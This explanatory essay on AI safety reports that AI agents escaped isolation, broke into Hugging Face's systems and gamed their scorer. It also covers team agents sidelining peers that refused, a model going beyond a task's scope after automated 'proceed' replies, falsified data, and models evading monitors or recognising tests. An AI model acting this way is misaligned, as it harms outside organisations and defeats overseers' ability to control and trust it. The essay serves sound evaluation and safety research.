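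### Whether aligned pieces make an aligned whole

Some researchers make the same argument about the properties they would most like an AI to have. A system made of interpretable parts may not be interpretable. Someone can understand transistors, how engineers wire them into a processor, and how to write and train a neural network from scratch, and still not know what goes on inside the trained network. A system made of mere tools may also be more than a tool, because if people can build a machine that pursues goals, they can build it out of transistors, which pursue none.

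The researchers extend this to alignment (whether a system has the aims its developers intend) and corrigibility (whether it accepts correction and shutdown). A supervisor could watch one logic gate in a computer and make sure it did nothing wrong. Doing this for every gate would hardly help to stop a malicious program, because each gate does the same job in a malicious program as in a harmless one.

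They allow for an exception when aligned agents are able enough to foresee the joint effects of their actions, because such agents can choose actions that keep the whole group aligned. People in large organisations usually can't foresee this much, and weak AI agents couldn't either. This matters for two plans in AI safety, which depend more on how their pieces fit together as the pieces get smaller. One would have thousands of researchers each explain a small circuit of a network, and the other would split a hard problem into pieces small enough for weak agents under close supervision.

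Defenders of these plans accept that not every combination will work, but argue that people can choose ones that do, as they have in chip factories and in the core of the Linux operating system, which has tens of millions of lines of code. They see the remaining work as engineering, and worry more that equally powerful systems that nobody can interpret will be easier to build. A sceptic doubts that people understand even factories and large software projects well enough to guarantee much about them.

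The two sides agree that a system doesn't automatically inherit the safety of its parts. People have more control over how the parts combine in some systems than in others. The builders of a team of agents decide which agents can exchange messages and which tools each can use, whereas training determines how the circuits in a network connect. Builders can also look for a narrower property that does carry over from the parts to the system. If no part can spend money, the system can't either, however its parts interact. If each of ten agents can spend up to £100, the group can spend at most £1,000. Such guarantees hold only if the list of parts is complete. If an agent persuades a customer to pay for something, the customer has in effect become a part of the system that the spending limits don't cover.

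The way parts communicate matters too. A plug and a socket fit together in only one way, but agents mostly communicate in ordinary language, which is an imperfect way to convey what one wants. A client who can't explain his wishes to a builder may get the wrong house even if both are honest and competent.

### Teams made from one model

Shen and colleagues tested whether alignment carries over from one agent to a team by giving the same 12 tasks to a single agent and a team that used the same model. In ten tasks, the agents acted as a consultancy and wrote business plans. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which American federal agencies had taken action against companies, such as a lender that had discriminated between borrowers. In the other two, the agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles, and false articles tended to get more views. The other decided which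 hospital patients to treat for sepsis while keeping costs down.

On average, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. For the business plans, the ethics score measured how closely a plan followed the published principles that Anthropic trains its models on. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a scale from 1 to 7, partly because they refused more often and a refusal got a perfect ethics score. Excluding refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. In a task about selling painkillers, for instance, single agents scored 5.16 and teams 3.42.

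The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents that worked on a narrow part of a task lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole task. When some agents in the consultancy refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and finished the plan without them.

A made-up example shows how much that last habit could matter. Suppose each of five agents would refuse a harmful task 90% of the time, independently of the others. If the work goes ahead whenever at least one agent is willing, it goes ahead 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of the time, compared with 10% for a single agent. If any agent can veto the work, it goes ahead 0.1⁵ of the time, or once in 100,000 tasks. Copies of one model will tend to refuse the same tasks, so both effects would be smaller in practice. But the same agents can still make a team that is more dangerous than any of them or much less dangerous, depending on a rule that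 isn't part of any agent.

Shen and colleagues chose tasks that set profit against ethics, and they don't claim that every model shows the gap. A language model graded the business plans, but people who rated 74 of them without knowing their origin found the same gap. The study shows that alignment can fail to carry over in realistic tasks, but not how often it does. Simple ways of adding a reviewer to the team didn't close the gap.

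Other recent studies offer similar but limited evidence. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) describes harm that arises when one aligned agent passes a task to another, with no malicious agent in the chain. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites findings that groups of models can develop biases that the individual models don't show. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) reports that agents working together broke more safety rules than single agents, and that over half of the agents broke some rule in every set-up tested. The comparison with single agents is incomplete because some of the rules concern how agents share information, and an agent on its own can't break those.

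*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) goes further and holds that tests of single agents cannot predict whether agents will collude, spread errors or leak information to one another. An incident in the summer of 2026 is a good case for examining that claim.

### The agents that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but many found a way to leave each other messages, and hundreds went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

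METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports about 1,200 agents on the main message board. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked in particular at 533 agents that had already been active on the board for some hours. Over 90% of them quickly joined the attack.

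Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents therefore worked together on ways to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Much of this effort was pointless, because they were trying to get past a check that OpenAI wasn't using.

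The agents divided up the work, and some acted as coordinators. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn something. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't find out what happens next, but in a group, one agent can submit early and arrange for the others to find out. METR believes that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, but it didn't run lone agents for comparison. It also had to rely on AI models to read most of the transcripts and warns that they made mistakes.

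The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR found one agent that called the activity malicious and did not take part. The others mostly continued, and many wrote that they wanted to help their "peers".

The agents in this incident were already misbehaving individually, so it isn't a clear example of safe parts making a dangerous whole. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computers had become more common during the training of the models involved. On 12 May, an agent in training had left a note asking other agents for a file. Later that month, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents using a message board during the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI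 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

So tests of single agents could have revealed a good deal, above all that these models would break rules when they were stuck. But the tests would have needed impossible tasks and plenty of time, because agents were more likely to join the board when their task was hard and they had longer to work on it. A short test with solvable tasks could have made the same models look much safer. The instructions and software the models ran with also mattered. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with those used in OpenAI's products.

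A test of one agent could hardly have shown that nine out of ten would join an attack once hundreds of others were discussing it, because the test would have included no other agents. Even one of METR's investigators titled a personal account of the incident *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The claim that single-agent tests can't predict group behaviour is therefore reasonable if it means that they can't show how far a group will go, but too strong if it means that they give no warning.

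*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the assembled system over many rounds in a controlled environment, because some failures take time to build up. OpenAI also plans more training and testing of agents in groups. This is sound advice, but the July incident shows two difficulties. The harm happened during a test, in an environment that OpenAI had built to contain the agents. Testers also have to know what the system consists of, and OpenAI thought it was running thousands of separate agents, so it had no reason to test them as a group.

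## Danger and control: which facts tell one system from another

The agents that broke into Hugging Face knew how to attack another company's systems, tended to try such things when they couldn't complete a task, and ran in an environment they could get out of. If any one of these had been missing, the break-in would not have happened.

What a system can do is its capability. Its propensity is what it tends to do when it has the ability and the chance, which includes obeying a user who asks for something harmful. Opportunity is what its surroundings allow, such as an internet connection that nobody watches. We can combine them in a rough formula:

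chance of harm in a task = chance of an opening × chance that the system takes it × chance that it succeeds

With invented figures of 1 in 10, 1 in 20 and 1 in 2, the chance of harm on each task is 1 in 400, so a service that handles a million tasks a day would do harm 2,500 times a day. If its operators closed every opening, that number would be zero, however capable or badly disposed the system was. In practice, the factors affect one another. A more capable system can create its own openings, as the agents in July did when they found a way to exchange messages despite their isolation.

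None of these factors follows from the fact that a system's parts determine its behaviour. Two computers can run identical copies of a model, one with an internet connection and one without. Both are equally determined, but only the connected one can reach someone else's server. Retraining can change a model's propensity, and a larger model can have new capabilities, but the weights, the inputs and the rest of the system still determine the output.

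### Two machines and one lever

Whether people can control a system also depends on more than the fact that its parts determine its behaviour. Engineers have an exact test of whether simple machines can be controlled, based on Rudolf Kalman's work from around 1960.

Suppose two numbers, x₁ and x₂, describe the state of a machine, and its operator has one lever, u, which pushes both numbers equally. Engineers write such a machine as

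x′ = Ax + Bu

Here x′ is the rate at which the state changes, A describes what the machine does by itself, and B describes how the lever acts on it. In this example B = (1, 1). We can compare two machines that have the same lever:

- The uneven machine has A = diag(1, 2), a grid with 1 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. So x₁′ = x₁ + u and x₂′ = 2x₂ + u.
- The even machine has A = diag(1, 1). So x₁′ = x₁ + u and x₂′ = x₂ + u.

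Both start at (1, 0), and the operator wants to bring them to (0, 0). He sets the lever to 2 for ln 2 (about 0.69) seconds, then to −8 for the same time.

| Machine | Start | After the lever is at 2 | After the lever is at −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | (1, 0) | (4, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Even | (1, 0) | (4, 2) | (0, −4) |

This works for the uneven machine, but no choice of u will work for the even one. Subtracting its second equation from its first eliminates u and gives (x₁ − x₂)′ = x₁ − x₂, so the gap between the two numbers grows at the same rate whatever the operator does. It quadruples from 1 to 4 in the time shown, and it can never become zero.

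One can find this out with Kalman's test, without trying any lever settings. For a machine with two numbers, the test uses two columns, B and AB. B is the direction in which the lever pushes the state, and AB, which is A multiplied by B, is the direction in which the machine's own motion then carries that push. The rank of [B, AB] is the number of independent directions the columns give. If the rank is 2, the operator can bring the machine to any state by timing his pushes. For the uneven machine the columns are (1, 1) and (1, 2), which point in different directions, so the rank is 2. For the even machine both columns are (1, 1), so the rank is 1 and the operator can't bring it to every state.

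Both machines are completely determined, and we know everything about them. Anyone who knows the lever settings can calculate and explain either machine's state at any later time. Yet only one of the machines is controllable, so a system can be determined, predictable and understood without being controllable.

A failed test doesn't mean a system is dangerous either. A machine with A = diag(−1, −1) and the same lever also has rank 1, so its operator can't steer it everywhere. But the operator doesn't need to, because with the lever at zero, both of the machine's numbers shrink towards zero, and so does the gap between them.

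### Controlling what one can't predict

A thermostat shows that people can control something without predicting it in detail. Suppose a room loses between 0 and 0.3 degrees every minute, depending on draughts and visitors that nobody can foresee. At the start of each minute, a thermostat turns the heater on if the temperature is below 20 degrees, and the heater adds 0.5 degrees during that minute. The room therefore warms by 0.2 to 0.5 degrees a minute when it is below 20, and cools by at most 0.3 when it is at 20 or above. Once the temperature is between 19.7 and 20.5 degrees, it stays in that range, although nobody can predict exactly what it will be at a given time.

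The guarantee depends on a working thermometer, a strong enough heater, and a limit on how fast the room loses heat. If somebody props the door open in January and the room loses 0.6 degrees a minute, the temperature falls even if the heater stays on.

These examples apply only partly to AI. They refute general inferences, but nobody can apply the rank test to a chatbot, because nobody has equations with a variable for "does serious harm". The thermostat's requirements are a better guide, since people who oversee an AI also need a way to notice trouble, a way to act on it, and enough time. Sometimes they only need to be able to stop the system, which is much easier than steering it.

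OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model in September, describes such an arrangement. Other programs monitor all of the model's work with tools and alert people who can stop it. The monitors read the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Astra puts less incriminating information into that reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The company expects that monitors reading only the actions would catch many highly destructive ones, but not a model that deliberately does badly on a test.

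In the thermostat example, this is equivalent to the thermometer becoming less accurate. Unlike a room with a thermostat, an AI may also learn how its monitors work. So feedback can make an unpredictable AI safer, but how much safer depends on properties of the model and its monitors that have to be measured.

### A test of capability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a test called Zero Energy, which simulates a company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the institute told models to gain administrative control of one part of the network but did not tell them how.

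Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra solved the simulation in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs had a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

This is strong evidence of a difference in capability. It is no evidence about propensity, because the models were doing what the testers had asked, and it is little evidence about opportunity. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, and a set-up mistake let them start further inside the network than intended. Security staff would have had many hours to notice an intruder, but the network had none, only automatic protection on its computers. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore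 warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

### A test of propensity

To learn what a model does without being asked, testers have to give it a different task and a chance to go beyond that task. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) did this for the institute before the model's release, in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. They gave models a difficult hacking exercise with a named target and a list of which parts of the network were in scope. An internet connection appeared to have been left on by accident. The model usually started from notes describing many failed attempts, as if it had been working for hours.

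Another language model simulated the response to each command, so no real system was within reach. The researchers had a language model write 100 scenarios, ran each five times, and turned off Astra's cyber classifiers, which normally block such activity. They counted how often a model tried to get harmful code into an outside software project beyond the scope of the exercise.

Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from a smaller set of scenarios. The description "only mathematics" applies equally to all three models.

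The words "despite being told not to" apply to only some of the runs. In the main test, the instructions listed what was in scope without mentioning the public internet. For the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often gone out of bounds, Souly and colleagues added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The number of runs with an attack fell from 26 out of 50 to 4 out of 49, so instructions strongly affect this model's behaviour but do not fully control it.

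In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked its operator for permission in 82% of runs, while the older models never asked. The only reply Astra got was an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. It treated this message as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that no person had written it. A developer could reasonably see the requests as an improvement and also conclude that requests from a system of this kind shouldn't get automatic replies.

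The comparison between the models mixes propensity with capability. To reach the last stage, a model had to get past obstacles such as creating an account, and many runs ended at these obstacles because the model ran out of turns. An equally willing but less skilled model would have scored lower, so the researchers treat their percentages as lower bounds.

### When two testers rank the models differently

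OpenAI ran its own tests of propensity, and they rank the two models the other way round.

| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get harmful code into an outside project | Souly and colleagues | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a barrier in office work | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Did something a user would strongly object to in coding work | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |

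In the test with a planted target, the models worked on some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, the collection OpenAI's agents had been working on in July. The answer was also available from a nearby computer outside the task. The coding figures come from 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to earlier models. The company replayed each task up to the final turn, then let Astra and Sol each continue it in a simulation. Astra got 34 serious flags and Sol got 73, but Astra got more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and similar credentials.

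Whether Astra is more inclined to misbehave than Sol has no single answer, because a propensity is a tendency in certain circumstances and these tests created different ones. The forbidden target in OpenAI's test was a planted computer that formed part of the testing equipment, while in AISI's it was an outside project on what looked like the internet. OpenAI had trained Astra on other tasks with penalties for cheating and unauthorised actions. That training may have carried over better to the planted computer than to the outside project, though neither set of tests establishes this.

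Both testers chose situations likely to bring the behaviour out and switched off safeguards that would often have stopped it, so the rates are not estimates of how often either model misbehaves for ordinary users. The coding test is closest to normal use and has by far the lowest rates. But low rates still matter when a model does a lot of work. At 0.063%, a million tasks would include about 630 serious incidents.

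The behaviour has also occurred outside simulations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test in July in which agents with open internet access took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute later named Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the model that pursued an attack of this sort. The incident led the institute to build the simulated test, and it is some evidence that such tests measure something real, though it involved another company's model.

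### The limits of watching what a system does

Even a perfect record of a system's behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this for an idealised AI in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the AI has beliefs about causes and effects, that these beliefs are accurate for the setting it was trained in, and that it always chooses what it believes will work best.

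In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call the pill and the injection. Blood pressure affects how well each one works. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives them all good blood pressure. Two AIs with different beliefs could have behaved identically until then.

| Patients | First AI's belief: pill works | First AI's belief: injection works | Second AI's belief: pill works | Second AI's belief: injection works |
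|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Both AIs choose the injection for ordinary patients, and both are right about every recorded outcome. For patients on the second drug, one still chooses the injection and the other switches to the pill.

They can differ because only 40% of ordinary patients have good blood pressure without the second drug. In that group the injection works for everyone and the pill for half, so this group contributes 20 percentage points to the injection's lead across all patients. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond when their blood pressure is good, so an AI could believe anything about their response. Its overall estimate could put the injection anywhere from 40 points behind to 80 points ahead.

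If 90% of ordinary patients already had good blood pressure, and those patients gave the injection a 30-point lead, no belief about the remaining 10% could reverse that lead, so observers could be sure that the AI would not choose the pill. Bellot and colleagues give the exact condition under which past behaviour rules out a choice in this way. Roughly, the new setting has to be common enough in what people have already observed.

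So behaviour is evidence, sometimes conclusive, but it is weakest for settings unlike the ones tested. Real systems may not meet the paper's assumptions, in which case their past behaviour is probably weaker evidence. Evidence from inside a network could help if it showed which of the two sets of beliefs an AI has.

Testers of language models face a version of this problem because they can't easily observe how a model behaves when it isn't being tested. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model mentioned this, Astra still got about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

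The same document includes results from the research organisation Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception. In a simulated research job, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about half of the samples at its highest setting. If Astra recognised half of the 10,000 runs as tests and always behaved well in those, its rate in the others would be 0.34%, twice the overall rate but still low. But if it recognised nearly all of them without showing it in its reasoning, its rate when it didn't suspect a test could be almost anything. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

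Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model may do things in what it takes to be a simulation that it wouldn't do in reality. Souly and colleagues found that Astra sometimes justified an attack by arguing that its target was simulated, and they think this may have contributed to its high rate. But a model that can convince itself that the world is a simulation is not much safer than one that doesn't care whether its targets are real. Astra also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real, and in one case it claimed that a string of 64 characters had only 63 and must therefore be fake.

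A test's results can also depend on how the test begins. In other tests, AISI found no model that sabotaged safety research unprompted. It also ran tests that started models in the middle of an attempt at sabotage, and it said those results "warrant close attention".

### Arguments that could turn out false

General arguments about AI can also be informative if their premises are true of some systems and false of others. For example, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning Is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitation learners, which are trained only to act as a person would in the same situation, would probably not cause human extinction.

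Cohen and Hutter argue that an accurate imitator of people would hardly ever do things that would wipe out humanity, because people hardly ever do them. If a person would take some disastrous step once in a billion chances, and the imitator is accurate enough never to make that step more than ten times as likely, then it takes the step at most once in 100 million chances. They also answer six opposing arguments, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking over its behaviour to pursue its own goals.

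Their reassurance comes from a training method, not from the fact that the system is mathematics, so it doesn't cover every AI. Developers first train language models to imitate text, but OpenAI then trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results and can reward methods that people would never use. The argument therefore doesn't cover Astra, and it would cover a pure imitator only if the imitation stayed accurate in unfamiliar situations. The argument is also only about extinction. An accurate imitator might still commit fraud, since people do so fairly often.

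The alarming side has informative arguments as well. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, set out the usual case for catastrophe in 2022, in *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case*, in order to look for gaps in it. Put briefly, the case has three premises:

1. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals.
2. Those goals will probably be bad ones by human standards.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will probably be very bad.

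Someone can dispute each of these premises with evidence. Grace responds to the premise that AI systems will pursue goals by pointing out that a system can be useful and behave somewhat like an agent without single-mindedly pursuing one outcome. She responds to the premise about bad goals by arguing that an AI may learn human values closely enough. Neural networks, for instance, learned to draw very convincing faces from examples, even though one might have expected any wrong detail to make a face look monstrous. Superhuman systems with bad goals also might not be able to take over, because people's power comes largely from working together and from their tools, not from individual intelligence.

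She also applies the whole argument to corporations. They can do things that no individual can, and they pursue goals that differ from what is good for humanity. If that were enough for catastrophe, corporations should have caused one by now. A defender of the argument can answer that corporations consist of people, who sometimes refuse to cooperate, and that future AI may exceed human ability by much more than corporations do. These are specific differences between AI and corporations, so the disagreement is then about how large they are, which people can investigate.

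### Safety cases

Developers can put such specific grounds into a safety case. AISI uses this term for a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, during training or in use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long relied on safety cases.

The simplest safety case is that a system can't cause a particular harm. In 2024 the institute published a template for arguing that a model can't carry out cyberattacks. Nobody can use that argument for Astra, which OpenAI rates "Critical" for hacking ability and which broke into the Zero Energy network in every completed run.

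A case for releasing Astra therefore has to rest on its propensities and on what its surroundings allow. OpenAI's case in September 2026 rested on claims of this kind, each of which could be false. The company relies mainly on its evidence that Astra respects limits better than Sol did, with monitoring as a further layer. It also added stricter isolation for its own work with the model.

Because the claims are specific, a critic can also check how well they fit together. Suppose a model attempts something harmful once in 1,000 tasks and monitors catch 99% of attempts. If these two rates are independent, there is one undetected attempt per 100,000 tasks. But a model that misbehaves deliberately may do it when it is least likely to be caught. If monitors catch only half of those attempts, there is one undetected attempt per 2,000 tasks. OpenAI's finding that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors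 on request is directly relevant to which estimate is closer to the truth.

### A question to ask of any statement

Readers can test a general statement about an AI's danger by asking whether it is equally true of a system known to be safe. "Its behaviour emerges from millions of weights" is true of a network that sorts holiday photographs, so that fact can't be what makes a chatbot dangerous. Readers can test a reassuring statement the same way, by comparing the AI with a system known to be dangerous. "It only follows its program" is true of the computer in a guided missile, so it doesn't show that an AI is safe.

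To test whether a fact about a chatbot is a sign of danger, it is better to compare the chatbot with systems that resemble it in most other ways. A photograph sorter is a poor comparison because almost any statement about a chatbot is false of it, including that it writes poems, which is not a sign of danger. Whether a fact separates dangerous systems from safe ones is also often a matter of degree. If a statement is true of most dangerous systems and a few safe ones, a likelihood ratio describes this better than a yes or no.

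The question is also useful for statements that rest on good experiments. Astra never attacked the planted computer in OpenAI's test, but it targeted outside projects in more than a quarter of AISI's simulated runs. OpenAI's result alone therefore doesn't distinguish Astra from a model that respects limits everywhere.
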